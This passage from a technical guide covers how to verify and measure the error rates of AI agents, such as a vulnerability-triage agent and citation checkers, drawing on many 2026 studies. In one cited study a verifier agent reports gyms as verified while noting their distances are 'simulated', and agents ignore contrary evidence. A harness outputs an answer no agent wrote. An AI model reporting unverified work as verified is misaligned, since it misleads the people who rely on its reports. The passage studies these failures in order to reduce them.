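This makes the worst failures easy to find. Before using such a program, the company should run it on at least one verdict that people know to be right, and then on right verdicts that rest on different reasons. For example, a program might require every "not affected" verdict to name the file where the agent looked for the vulnerable function. That would be sensible for some reports, but the program would reject a correct verdict on a service that runs a version without the flaw, because the agent had no need to open a file.

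A low false acceptance rate is not enough, because a verifier may also reject most valid solutions. On the tasks that involved an application's state, programs written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted none of the solutions designed to fool them, but they accepted only 23% of valid ones. Raising the effort level did not help much. In one comparison, GPT-6-astra's programs for the tool-calling tasks accepted 63 more valid solutions at high effort than at low effort. However, they also accepted 128 invalid solutions that the low-effort programs had rejected, and rejected only three invalid solutions that the low-effort programs had accepted.

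Checks written by people have errors too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and removed 45 because the benchmarks' own checks were faulty. In 35 of the 45, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. Gupta and Joshi found that ordinary software tests usually err by accepting wrong programs, because the tests do not cover every case. They conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends on what it tests and who built it.

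### When errors are rare

The flaw-checking agent is wrong 20% of the time, often enough that most of its verifier's rejections are correct. If errors were rare, a much larger share of the same verifier's rejections would be wrong. The share of answers that are wrong before the check is called the base rate. It matters a great deal in checking citations, where a fabricated reference may be one among hundreds of real ones.

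*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on 2,526 references, some real and some with one of 14 kinds of error, such as an invented conference or a title that differs from a real one by a word or two. The checkers included a program that only looked up each reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, and twelve language models working from memory. These thirteen checkers falsely rejected between 4.3% and 70.2% of the real references. A checker's detection rate is the share of bad references that it flags.

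Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 91.6% of bad references and raised false alarms on 16.1% of real ones, which sounds useful. Now suppose it checks 1,000 references of which 2% are fabricated. It flags 18 of the 20 fabricated ones, but also 158 of the 980 real ones. Only about one flag in ten is right. With a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate a, the share of flags that are right is

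bd / (bd + (1 − b)a).

The table gives this share at a 2% base rate for some of the checkers.

| Checker | Detection | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
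| Two stages, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 catches almost the same share of bad references as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it wrongly flags more than four times as many real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest share of correct flags among the checkers that work from memory, but it misses more than half of the bad references. The best choice depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with the time a person spends on a false alarm.

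Kim, Brendel and Reizinger consider it realistic that 2% of references in conference papers are fabricated, but that may be too high. They cite an audit by the company GPTZero, which found fabricated citations in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. That is about 1% of papers, and since a paper has dozens of references, the share of references that are fabricated must be far lower unless the audit missed most fabricated citations. If 0.1% of references were fabricated, fewer than one in 150 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags would be right. Flags on an agent's own output would be right more often. Rao and colleagues estimated that 3% to 13% of the links in models' answers were fabricated, and at a rate of 10%, almost two in five flags would be right.

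Database lookups raised both detection and false alarms. GPT-5.1's detection rate rose by 13 percentage points and its false alarm rate by about 7. In the same round of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it could call a lookup program. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, but each database lacks many real papers. A better rule is to flag a reference only if every database lacks it or a record contradicts it. The flaw-checking verifier needs a similar rule, because finding no call to the vulnerable function in one folder does not show that the service never calls it.

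The two-stage version in the last row is designed to be cautious in this way. A rule-based program called bibtex-updater first checks each reference against databases and labels it verified, hallucinated or uncertain. Only the uncertain references go to a language model, which can make up to five lookups. If the model cannot decide either, the system flags the reference. The model therefore cannot raise false alarms about the many references the program has already verified.

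This version's score is an upper bound because Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark's list of error types. The program's checks partly match the benchmark's errors, and it may do worse on errors its developers didn't anticipate. On a second set of references, the two-stage version's false-alarm rate rose from 3.7% to 5.8%. If detection stayed at 99%, about one flag in four would be right at a 2% base rate, which is still far better than the models alone.

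The false alarm rates are less stable than they look in the table. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September, apparently because the service that hosted the model had changed. Papers newer than a model's training text also caused false alarms, and GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of real recent papers. Rewording the prompt changed the models' ranking much less than their rates, so a builder can use such a table to choose a model but should measure its rates with the prompt and documents it will work with in practice.

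It is also hard to decide what counts as an error. If a reference names a real paper but the wrong conference, one reader may call it hallucinated and another a typing mistake. When Kim, Brendel and Reizinger treated flagging a real work with wrong details as a false accusation, bibtex-updater alone ranked ahead of the two-stage version. The company faces the same choice with a verdict that is right for the wrong reason. Before it measures the verifier, it should decide whether rejecting such a verdict counts as a success or a mistake.

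### Which questions a fixed check can settle

The company would prefer to settle as much as possible with ordinary code and keep the language model for questions that need judgement, such as whether an attacker could realistically reach a particular function. Even if a search for the function's name finds nothing, an attacker may still be able to reach it, because the service may call the function through another library.

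One way to sort the questions is to ask a model. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested this with four models on 832 conditions from sources that included the EU's AI Act, American financial guidance and the rules of a working AI agent. For each condition, a model had to say whether a fixed procedure could settle it or whether it needed judgement. One of the paper's examples is a duty to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material.

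The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but disagreed on regulations, where some overstated what a fixed check could settle and others understated it. All four tended to overstate it on the agent's own rules. They classified between 29% and 71% of the conditions that needed judgement as ones a fixed check could settle, and a newer reasoning model did so for 92%. GPT-4o was the most cautious of the four on regulations and the least cautious on the agent's rules, so choosing a cautious model does not solve the problem. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules sound mechanical because they mention data fields, such as a record of customer consent.

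These percentages are rough, because only 24 of the agent's conditions needed judgement (so 71% is 17 conditions) and a language model supplied the labels that counted as correct. Wrongly sending a condition to code is still the worse error, because the condition gets a definite "pass" every time and no one looks at it again, whereas needlessly sending one to a judge only adds one model call.

Asking several models and keeping only the conditions they all call checkable works well when the models make different errors. On regulations, 97.0% of those conditions really were checkable. On the agent's rules, where the models made the same mistake, the figure fell to 83%. A longer rubric with worked examples made the models agree more often but did not make them more accurate.

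Rhodes also tried writing a check for each condition and comparing its results with those of a judge model. Agreement with the judge rose from 30% to 77% across groups of conditions, but the share of conditions that a fixed check could settle stayed the same, so agreement was the wrong measure. The judge had the same blind spot as the models that proposed the checks, which led it to approve them.

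Rhodes settled on testing the check itself, without asking a model. The check must read only data that the agent cannot write. Its result must change when the relevant data changes, and stay the same when the record is reworded without changing its meaning. For the flaw-checking agent, the first requirement rules out a check that reads the agent's own summary. To test the second, the company could add a call to the vulnerable function to a copy of the code, perhaps through another library, and see whether the check's result changes. Rhodes found that these tests rejected most of the conditions that the models had wrongly agreed on, though they also rejected some good checks.

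### Judging research proposals

A verifier has the least evidence to judge by when nobody can look up the right answer or test it soon. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one such case, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four experienced researchers separately scored the proposals for each research question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

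The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time. The tested models scored from about 41% to 60%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the highest of these scores could be due to chance.

Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. One possible reason is that models judge proposals by how closely they answer the question in the prompt. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing and would fit that explanation.

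The comparison with people also needs care. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so the 77% comes from selecting pairs on which people were likely to agree. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers who had talked, since the models had no such discussion. A commenter also objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had no web search.

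*SoundnessBench* (2026) tested models on the simpler task of accepting or rejecting a single proposal. With an ordinary prompt, the models accepted about 65% of the proposals that experts considered unsound and rejected about 9% of the sound ones. At those rates, if 20% of a batch were unsound, 15% of the accepted proposals would still be unsound. With a stricter prompt, the models rejected 85% of the unsound proposals. But a combined score for sound and unsound proposals rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, which suggests that the models also rejected many sound ones.

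Models have done better when researchers trained them on past results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 pairs of past research ideas, each labelled with the idea that had worked better on benchmarks. Combined with a search for related papers, it picked the better idea in 64.4% of 45 new pairs and clearly beat a group of 25 human experts. Forty-five pairs is a small test, and benchmark results are easier to predict than a researcher's opinion of a proposal's value. Still, the flaw-checking company could similarly train a verifier on old reports that people have already settled, as long as it kept some back to measure how often the verifier was wrong.

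## Combining the techniques: order, number of checks and cost

A verifier can reject a wrong verdict but cannot supply a missing document, and voting across runs cannot recover a passage that none of them retrieved. Most builders therefore need several techniques, and they have to decide which comes first, how many checks to add, and whether a check achieves more than spending the same money another way.

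### An order for the flaw-checking agent

The company could arrange its agent's work in six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Errors it can catch that earlier stages cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | The agent finds the notice, the installed versions and the code, and judges whether they are sufficient | Facts the model would otherwise make up |
| Record | The harness logs the source, version and passage behind each claim | Claims with no source, and citations to documents the agent never opened |
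| Answer | The agent runs fixed checks, such as comparing version numbers, and gives a verdict with reasons | Mistakes that a program can settle |
| Sample or revise | The harness takes a vote over several runs, or the agent revises its verdict in light of new evidence | Slips that vary between runs, and conclusions that new evidence contradicts |
| Verify | A different model, with its own search tools, looks for reasons to reject the verdict | Misreadings that every run repeats, and misconceptions the verifier does not share |
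| Pass on | The harness sends rejected or disputed verdicts to a person | Errors that the models suspect but cannot settle |

Retrieval comes first because its errors affect everything after it. If every run and the verifier read the same outdated notice, neither the vote nor the verifier will catch the error. The agent has to keep its record as it works, not afterwards. If the company takes a vote over whole runs, each run repeats the first three stages.

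The verifier's reason for rejecting a verdict should determine where the agent resumes. An agent that left a folder out of its search needs to search again, but one that misread a version range only needs to reread the notice.

A check at the end may come too late for anyone to use its result. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) planted wrong numbers in the work of a chain of agents writing reports. Without checks, 60.7% of the errors survived. Running a program that checked the numbers after the last agent only cut this to 58.4%, while running it after every handover cut it to 16.2%. The comparison overstates the importance of timing, because the check at the end could only flag an error, with no agent left to correct it. Sending the report back to the agents would presumably have helped.

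In about a third of the cases the early checks caught, the next agent removed the wrong number without adding the right one. With these checks, the average quality score fell from 4.16 to 3.93 out of 5.

A builder who cannot check the work after every step can find out where checks matter most. *Sherlock* (2025) describes a system that inserts faults at different steps, measures how much each one affects the final result, and uses those measurements to decide where to place verifiers.

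### The cost of voting at every step

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out how many model calls an agent needs to complete a chain of steps reliably when a single uncorrected mistake spoils the result. One option is to take a vote at every step. Suppose there are n steps and A possible wrong answers at each, and the right answer leads the likeliest wrong one by a margin h. To keep the chance of any mistake below δ, it is enough to take this many votes per step:

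(2/h²) ln(An/δ).

The number of samples needed at each step grows slowly with the length of the task. With one possible wrong answer per step and a target error rate of 5%, going from 50 steps to 500 raises the number by a third. As with a single vote, halving the margin quadruples it. Zhao and colleagues also prove that on the hardest tasks of this kind, no method that only samples answers at each step can do much better. Reducing the number much further requires feedback on whether an answer is right.

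The formula is conservative. For 50 steps that are each right 99% of the time, it gives 15 votes per step. If slips are independent, three votes per step reduce the share of failed runs from 39.5% to 1.5%, using 150 calls instead of 50. Neither vote count applies if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step.

### Retrying until a verifier accepts

An agent can also make a new attempt whenever a verifier rejects its answer, and stop at the first answer that passes. If a share e of attempts is wrong, the verifier has a false acceptance rate of f and a false rejection rate of g, and an answer must pass t independent checks, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

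ef^t / (ef^t + (1 − e)(1 − g)^t).

At the earlier example's rates (20% wrong attempts, 30% false acceptance and 10% false rejection), one check leaves 7.7% of accepted answers wrong, the same as without retries. A second independent check lowers this to 2.7%.

But the checks may not be independent. Suppose a tenth of the wrong answers always pass, perhaps because the verifier makes the same error. If one check still accepts 30% of all wrong answers, it accepts about 22% of the other nine tenths.

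| Checks an answer must pass | Wrong, if checks are independent | Wrong, if a tenth of wrong answers always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| 10 | less than 0.001% | 6.7% |

In the last column, the error rate falls at first and then rises. Of every 1,000 attempts, 200 are wrong, and 20 of those pass every check. After three checks, 583 right answers and 22 wrong ones remain. Each check rejects another 10% of the right answers, so after ten checks only 279 remain, along with the 20 wrong answers that pass every check. The error rate is then 20 of 299, or 6.7%. The agent retries the rejected answers, and each new batch of attempts contains more wrong answers that pass every check.

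The error rate keeps rising with more checks only if each check rejects right answers at random. If the verifier rejected the same right answers every time, more checks would remove few others, and the error rate would level off. In either case, after two or three checks, a different kind of check will help more than another of the same kind.

The formula also treats all reports as equally difficult, so a new attempt on any report is right 80% of the time. In the example with 150 misleading reports, a new attempt on one of them is right only 12% of the time. The next table compares ways of handling those 1,000 reports. It counts each run or check as one call and assumes that the verifier's error rates are the same for every kind of verdict.

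| Method | Calls per report | Verdicts delivered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Vote of three | 3 | 1,000 | 160 |
| Vote of five | 5 | 1,000 | 152 |
| One check, retry until accepted | 2.8 | 1,000 | 130 |
| Two checks, retry until accepted | 5.9 | 1,000 | 76 |
| One check, rejected verdicts go to a person | 2 | 780 | 60 |

Retrying rejected verdicts delivers 220 more verdicts than passing them to a person, but about 70 of the extra verdicts are wrong. The verifier rejects many verdicts on the misleading reports, and the agent then repeats the mistake until the verifier accepts it. Limiting the agent to one or two retries before a person takes over would avoid most of these errors.

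The checks look better than voting here because the verifier catches most of the misconceptions. If the verifier shared them and accepted every wrong verdict on the 150 misleading reports, one check with retries would leave 158 errors, about as many as a vote of three.

Retrying from a damaged state may achieve little. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 12 failed runs on command-line tasks and had three GPT-5.6 models retry, verify the result or hand over to a new agent. Between 1.4% and 8.3% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model and how the researchers chose among these actions. The model failed to follow the test's protocol in 487 of the 864 attempts, so the success rates partly reflect those failures. The tasks were also hard enough that an agent had already failed them once, and a fresh start might not have done much better.

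### How far apart to place checks

An agent can instead work through several steps, check the result, and return to the last accepted point if the check fails. Frequent checks cost more, but rare checks mean repeating more work after a failure. Zhao and colleagues calculate the expected cost of n steps with a check after every k steps. If each step fails with probability e and a perfect check costs c times as much as a step, the cost is

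(n/k)(k + c)(1 − e)^(−k).

The cheapest spacing is

k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − e).

When errors are rare and checks take little compute, the best spacing is close to √(c/e). For the flaw-checking agent, with 50 steps that each fail 1% of the time and a check that takes as much compute as one step, the best spacing is about 9.5 steps. The whole task would take the compute of 101 steps with a check after every step, 61 with a check after every ten steps, and 84 with a single check at the end. If a check took as much compute as four steps, the best spacing would be about 18 steps.

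These figures assume that each check uses a fixed amount of compute, as when a program tests the current result. If the verifier has to read everything since the last check, the compute per check grows with the number of steps in between. When it is purely proportional to that number, checking every step uses the least compute overall.

Combining a cheap, imperfect check after each step with an expensive, perfect check at longer intervals can cost less than using either check alone. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, each of 1,020 steps fails 5% of the time. Using only the expensive check costs 1.81 times as much as running the steps without checks, and using only the cheap check, twice per step, costs 1.63 times as much. Using the cheap check once per step and the expensive one every 51 steps costs 1.41 times as much, and the final result is always right.

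### The tests with GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested some of these predictions on GPT-6 Astra. They first linked mathematics problems into chains of 16, in which each problem depended on the previous answer. The model got every problem right in 64 of 70 chains when it solved a whole chain in one call, and in 65 when it solved one problem per call and each call included everything that had come before. It got all 70 chains right when each call contained only the information needed and a verifier checked the answer.

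The gain over a single call is probably real, though 70 successes are also compatible with a true success rate of about 95%. Unlike the single call, the best method both split the task and added a verifier. Splitting alone, with the full history, raised the number of successes by only one. Providers usually charge by the token, a word fragment that a model reads or writes. The best method used 3,217 input tokens per chain, compared with 1,311 for the single call and 35,124 for splitting with the full history.

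The other tests varied the spacing between checks. The model worked through 16 arithmetic steps with 16-digit numbers and got each step wrong about 4.9% of the time. When the researchers counted a check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, the formula predicted that checking every 4, 8 or 16 steps, respectively, would take the least total work of the spacings they tried, and the measurements agreed.

They then ran several policies on 100 new chains each. Using a rule they had fixed beforehand, they chose to check every four steps. In these runs, that policy was the cheapest to meet their 90% success target. It failed on one of its 100 chains and cost as much as predicted.

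Both spacing tests relied on a programmed check that calculated the correct result of each group of steps. The cost did not include this calculation, and a program that can do it could complete the task without the model. The tests therefore support the formula for tasks with a reliable check, but they do not show that a language model could provide one.

The researchers also found that the independence assumptions did not hold exactly. Some steps were much harder than others, and the model's own verifier accepted natural mistakes and deliberately corrupted answers at different rates. A builder should therefore test the verifier on mistakes the agent actually makes.

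### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to every step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The small model GPT-4.1 mini made each move in a separate call and completed the puzzle without a mistake.

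For each move, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If 1 in 1,000 answers is wrong, an agent that accepts an answer once it leads by two votes would complete the million moves about 35% of the time. With a lead of three, it would do so about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But if each call covers several moves, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because matching answers become rare.

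The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than about 750 tokens. This had little effect on the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. Each prompt included a strategy, so the model only had to apply it to the current position. The moves were similar and their right answers were known, so the researchers could measure the error rate on a sample before paying for the full run. A program could check whether two answers matched exactly. Above all, the right move was the model's most likely answer. When GPT-4.1 mini tried the same 10,000 moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting.

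Some of the flaw-checking agent's work is similar, such as copying the version range from a notice. Deciding whether an attacker could reach a function is different, because no prompt contains a complete method for it and a misconception can make the wrong answer the most likely one. Meyerson and colleagues make the same distinction between carrying out a plan and devising one, and leave devising plans largely to future work.

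### Evidence that agents had but did not use

Adding stages does not help if the agents ignore what those stages find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang and colleagues) traced where 95 failed runs first went wrong and looked for evidence that could have prevented each failure. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it, though in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

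An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully fixed it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so it soon got stuck again. Going back to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it after going back.

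For each run, the study lists the controls that would have observed the fault and been able to act on it.

| Control | Runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Task requirements fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the files or websites again | 43% |
| Rule for stopping when progress stalls | 40% |
| Provenance for stored facts | 38% |
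| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

Provenance was the most direct control in 20 runs, more than any other control, mainly because a rule against storing claims without sources would have stopped many fabrications.

Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and the paper reports no measure of Claude's agreement with human annotators. On the runs that also had human labels, the point where Claude placed the start of the error was within one step of the human-labelled decisive mistake in 59% of cases. The percentages in the table are judgements about what a control would have reached, and nobody has rerun the agents with the controls in place. The study covers only failures, so it cannot show how often a judge looking for contrary evidence would have raised a false alarm in a successful run.

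The harness can also cause failures. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the main agent, and in 25 of those 26 the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. If the company's agent crashes, the harness should return "no verdict".

### A combined system on contracts

*RagHarnessDebugger* (Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues, 2026) measured what several stages added in a system that judged whether a confidentiality agreement supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. The system retrieved passages, and a model gave an answer. That model and a second one then reread the passages without seeing the answer. If they disagreed with the first answer, the system could search for more evidence, produce new answers and have a model choose among them. The table shows results for 800 answers, from two models on 400 questions.

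| | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 77.75% | – | – |
| With better ranking of passages | 80.25% | – | – |
| First version with repairs | 80.12% | 33 | 34 |
| Revised version with repairs | 81.38% | 15 | 6 |

Better retrieval added 2.5 percentage points. The first repair version added a lot of work and changed many answers, but its corrections and new mistakes cancelled out. The revised version started the repair stage less readily and cost about 30% less than the first. It scored 1.1 points higher than better retrieval alone (plausible range 0.1 to 2.3). Results on 22 other contracts were similar.

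The gain came from a veto, which kept the original answer whenever a blind reader objected to a proposed replacement. Without the veto, the revised version would have corrected 40 answers and spoiled 46. The veto blocked 25 of those corrections and 40 of the new mistakes. None of the 33 extra follow-up searches and readings on these contracts changed the final answer. In many of the follow-ups where the original answer was wrong, the system could choose only among answers it already had, none of which was right.

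### Comparisons at equal cost

Researchers usually measure what each stage contributes by removing it and running the rest. In *RW-Post* (2026), a fact-checking system's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 37.3% without text retrieval, but only to between 52.7% and 54.1% without planning, image retrieval or intermediate reasoning. In *HabitatAgent* (2026), a housing-advice system's accuracy fell from 95% to 75% without its method of choosing how to search, to 88% without a check on what it stored in memory, and to 85% without its checks of facts and names. Both results favour putting retrieval first.

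Removing a stage usually also lowers the system's cost, so these tests cannot show whether the benefit came from the stage itself or just from the extra calls. In *VeriHarness* (2026), for example, merging two separate investigations into one context lowered the score on every benchmark but also cost less. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the model, tasks and token budget fixed, and warns that components interact. If retrieval helps only when another component summarises the results, removing retrieval measures its value only in combination with that component.

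Few studies remove one technique at a time while keeping compute equal, and none of those described here does so for retrieval, voting, revision and verification together. Most of the available comparisons set one technique against another. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared methods using equal numbers of tokens on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and repeated sampling beat both Self-Refine and Reflexion. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) also found that self-revision brought small gains for the tokens it used, and that voting did at least as well as debate among several models. These were small models, and a larger one might make better use of a review.

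Using more tokens can also reduce accuracy. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) tested a team of agents that used close to 30 times as many tokens as a direct answer and had the lowest accuracy on both mathematics and programming. Self-revision corrected five mathematics answers and made one correct answer wrong, but on programming it corrected four and made 51 wrong.

There is less evidence for verification when compute is held equal. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compared a verifier that checks mathematical reasoning step by step with a rule that accepts an answer only if eight samples agree. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers the verifier accepted were right (88%), compared with 29 of the 35 accepted by the agreement rule (83%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but the verifier also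 processed far more input tokens, so its total was more than twice as high.

How the checks are organised may matter as much as how many there are. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) used language models to check automatically generated web tasks, rather than answers. Directing the checks to the parts most likely to be faulty raised the share of feasible tasks to 87.4%, from 70.4% with a single verifier, at nearly the same token budget.

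An expensive verifier can also be worth using. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tries to refute each proposed change before making it. With three of four models, it completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as a basic agent, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. The refutation step was worst at detecting required changes that the agent never proposed, because it had nothing to check. For the same reason, the flaw-checking agent needs a list of required searches.

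*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this choice by having the answer, the verifier and one retry share a single token budget. A check is then worth adding if it reduces errors more than using those tokens on the answer would. The company can apply the same test to reports with known answers by comparing its full system with a plain vote, or a single run of a stronger model, at the same total cost. That total should include people's time, because the half-hours spent on rejected verdicts may cost more than all the model calls.

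## Measuring the errors that remain and deciding what can be claimed

Comparing systems at equal cost shows the company which one to use. The company still has to find out how many of that system's verdicts are wrong and decide what to tell the people who rely on them.

Suppose the company chooses one run per report followed by one verifier, and passes rejected verdicts to a person. At the error rates assumed earlier, this system delivers 780 of 1,000 verdicts and gets 60 of them (7.7%) wrong. The company does not know these figures, so it has to estimate them.

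### Measuring the error rate

The company should draw its test cases at random from the agent's verdicts in real use. Famous flaws make poor test cases because they may have appeared in the model's training data. Choosing verdicts that look doubtful would overstate the agent's error rate.

The people who work out the right answers should not see the agent's verdicts. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, readers accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, so someone who starts from the agent's reasons will miss errors. Labelling 200 cases takes 100 hours at half an hour each. A second person should label some of the same cases, because mistakes in the labels limit how accurately the test can measure the agent's errors. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect agent will seem to be wrong 2% of the time.

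The company should also count harmful errors separately. A wrong "affected" wastes an engineer's afternoon, while a wrong "not affected" leaves a hole that an attacker can use. Suppose the sample of 200 gives these results:

| Verdict | In the sample | Wrong | Share wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not affected" | 140 | 5 | 3.6% | 1.5% to 8.1% |
| "Affected" | 60 | 10 | 16.7% | 9.3% to 28.0% |
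| All | 200 | 15 | 7.5% | 4.6% to 12.0% |

The intervals show how much the luck of the draw could have affected each result. If the company repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. These come from the Wilson formula. If a share p of n cases is wrong, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Halving the width takes about four times as many cases.

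A sample with no errors only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate were 1%, the company would still have a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of finding no errors in 300 cases, so a clean sample of that size rules out only rates above about 1%. In general, n clean cases rule out rates above about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean cases, or 1,500 hours of labelling. One error in 3,000 cases would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

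### Comparing two versions

The company should test two versions of the agent on the same cases. Suppose the old version gets 30 of 200 reports wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong. If each version had its own sample of 200, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if both ran on the same 200 reports, the new version might have fixed 12 of the old version's errors and made 2 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

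Both versions must also have the same budget. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents write a program and a proof about it. The system succeeded in 7.79% of its attempts at a set of competition problems, about four times the 1.88% that another group had published for the same model. But the two groups used different procedures and allowed different amounts of repair, so the figures do not show how much of the gain comes from the system's design, as the paper acknowledges.

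### When the figure stops applying

The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for later changes. In the earlier example, 15% of the reports triggered a misconception, and the agent got 88% of those wrong, compared with 8% of the others. If the share of misleading reports doubled to 30% and the agent stayed the same, its error rate before checking would rise from 20% to 32%. The error rate among delivered verdicts would rise from 7.7% to 13.6%, outside the interval the company measured.

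The model can change too, sometimes without notice, as Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found with a hosted model. A new source, such as an unreliable scanner, can also raise the error rate.

The company should measure again after its own changes, and keep labelling a few random verdicts every week to catch changes it did not make. It also needs new cases from time to time, because the agent will probably do better on cases developers have used to improve it than on ones they haven't.

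### Three kinds of claim

People use "reliable" and "verified" for claims that rest on very different evidence.

| Claim | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error rate | 7.5% of a random sample of verdicts were wrong | A fair sample, correct labels and no important change since |
| Statistical guarantee over many cases | At least 90% of the agent's answer sets will contain the right verdict | New cases that resemble the labelled ones |
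| Proof that one answer meets a specification | This program does not crash on any input under 64 MB | A specification that matches what people want, and an accurate model of the machine |

Only a proof applies to an individual answer. The other two claims are about averages, so a particular verdict can be wrong even when the average is good.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases, called calibration cases, to give a guarantee about new ones. It returns a set of answers, which is larger when the agent is less certain. For the flaw-checking agent, it could work as follows:

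1. Run the agent ten times on each of n labelled reports. Score the right verdict by the share of runs that gave the other one.
2. Choose α, the share of sets that may leave out the right verdict. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new report, score both verdicts in the same way and return each one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

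With 199 labelled reports and an α of 10%, the threshold is the 180th lowest score. If the new report comes from the same source, the score of its right verdict is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold. This holds however bad the agent is, because a bad agent produces more sets that contain both verdicts.

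Suppose the threshold comes out at 0.8. The method then returns a single verdict when at least nine of the ten runs agree, and otherwise returns both, which the company can treat as a reason to ask a person. In the example with 150 misleading reports, the results would look like this:

| | Single right verdict | Single wrong verdict | Both verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 ordinary reports | 690 | 0 | 160 |
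| 150 misleading reports | 0 | 99 | 51 |
| All 1,000 | 690 | 99 | 211 |

The right verdict is in 901 of the 1,000 sets, which meets the method's 90% guarantee. But 99 of the 789 single verdicts (12.5%) are wrong. This error rate is above 10% because the guarantee also counts the 211 sets that contain both verdicts, which cannot be wrong. All 99 errors are on misleading reports. Variants of the method can limit the error rate among single verdicts instead, so the company has to check which rate a guarantee covers.

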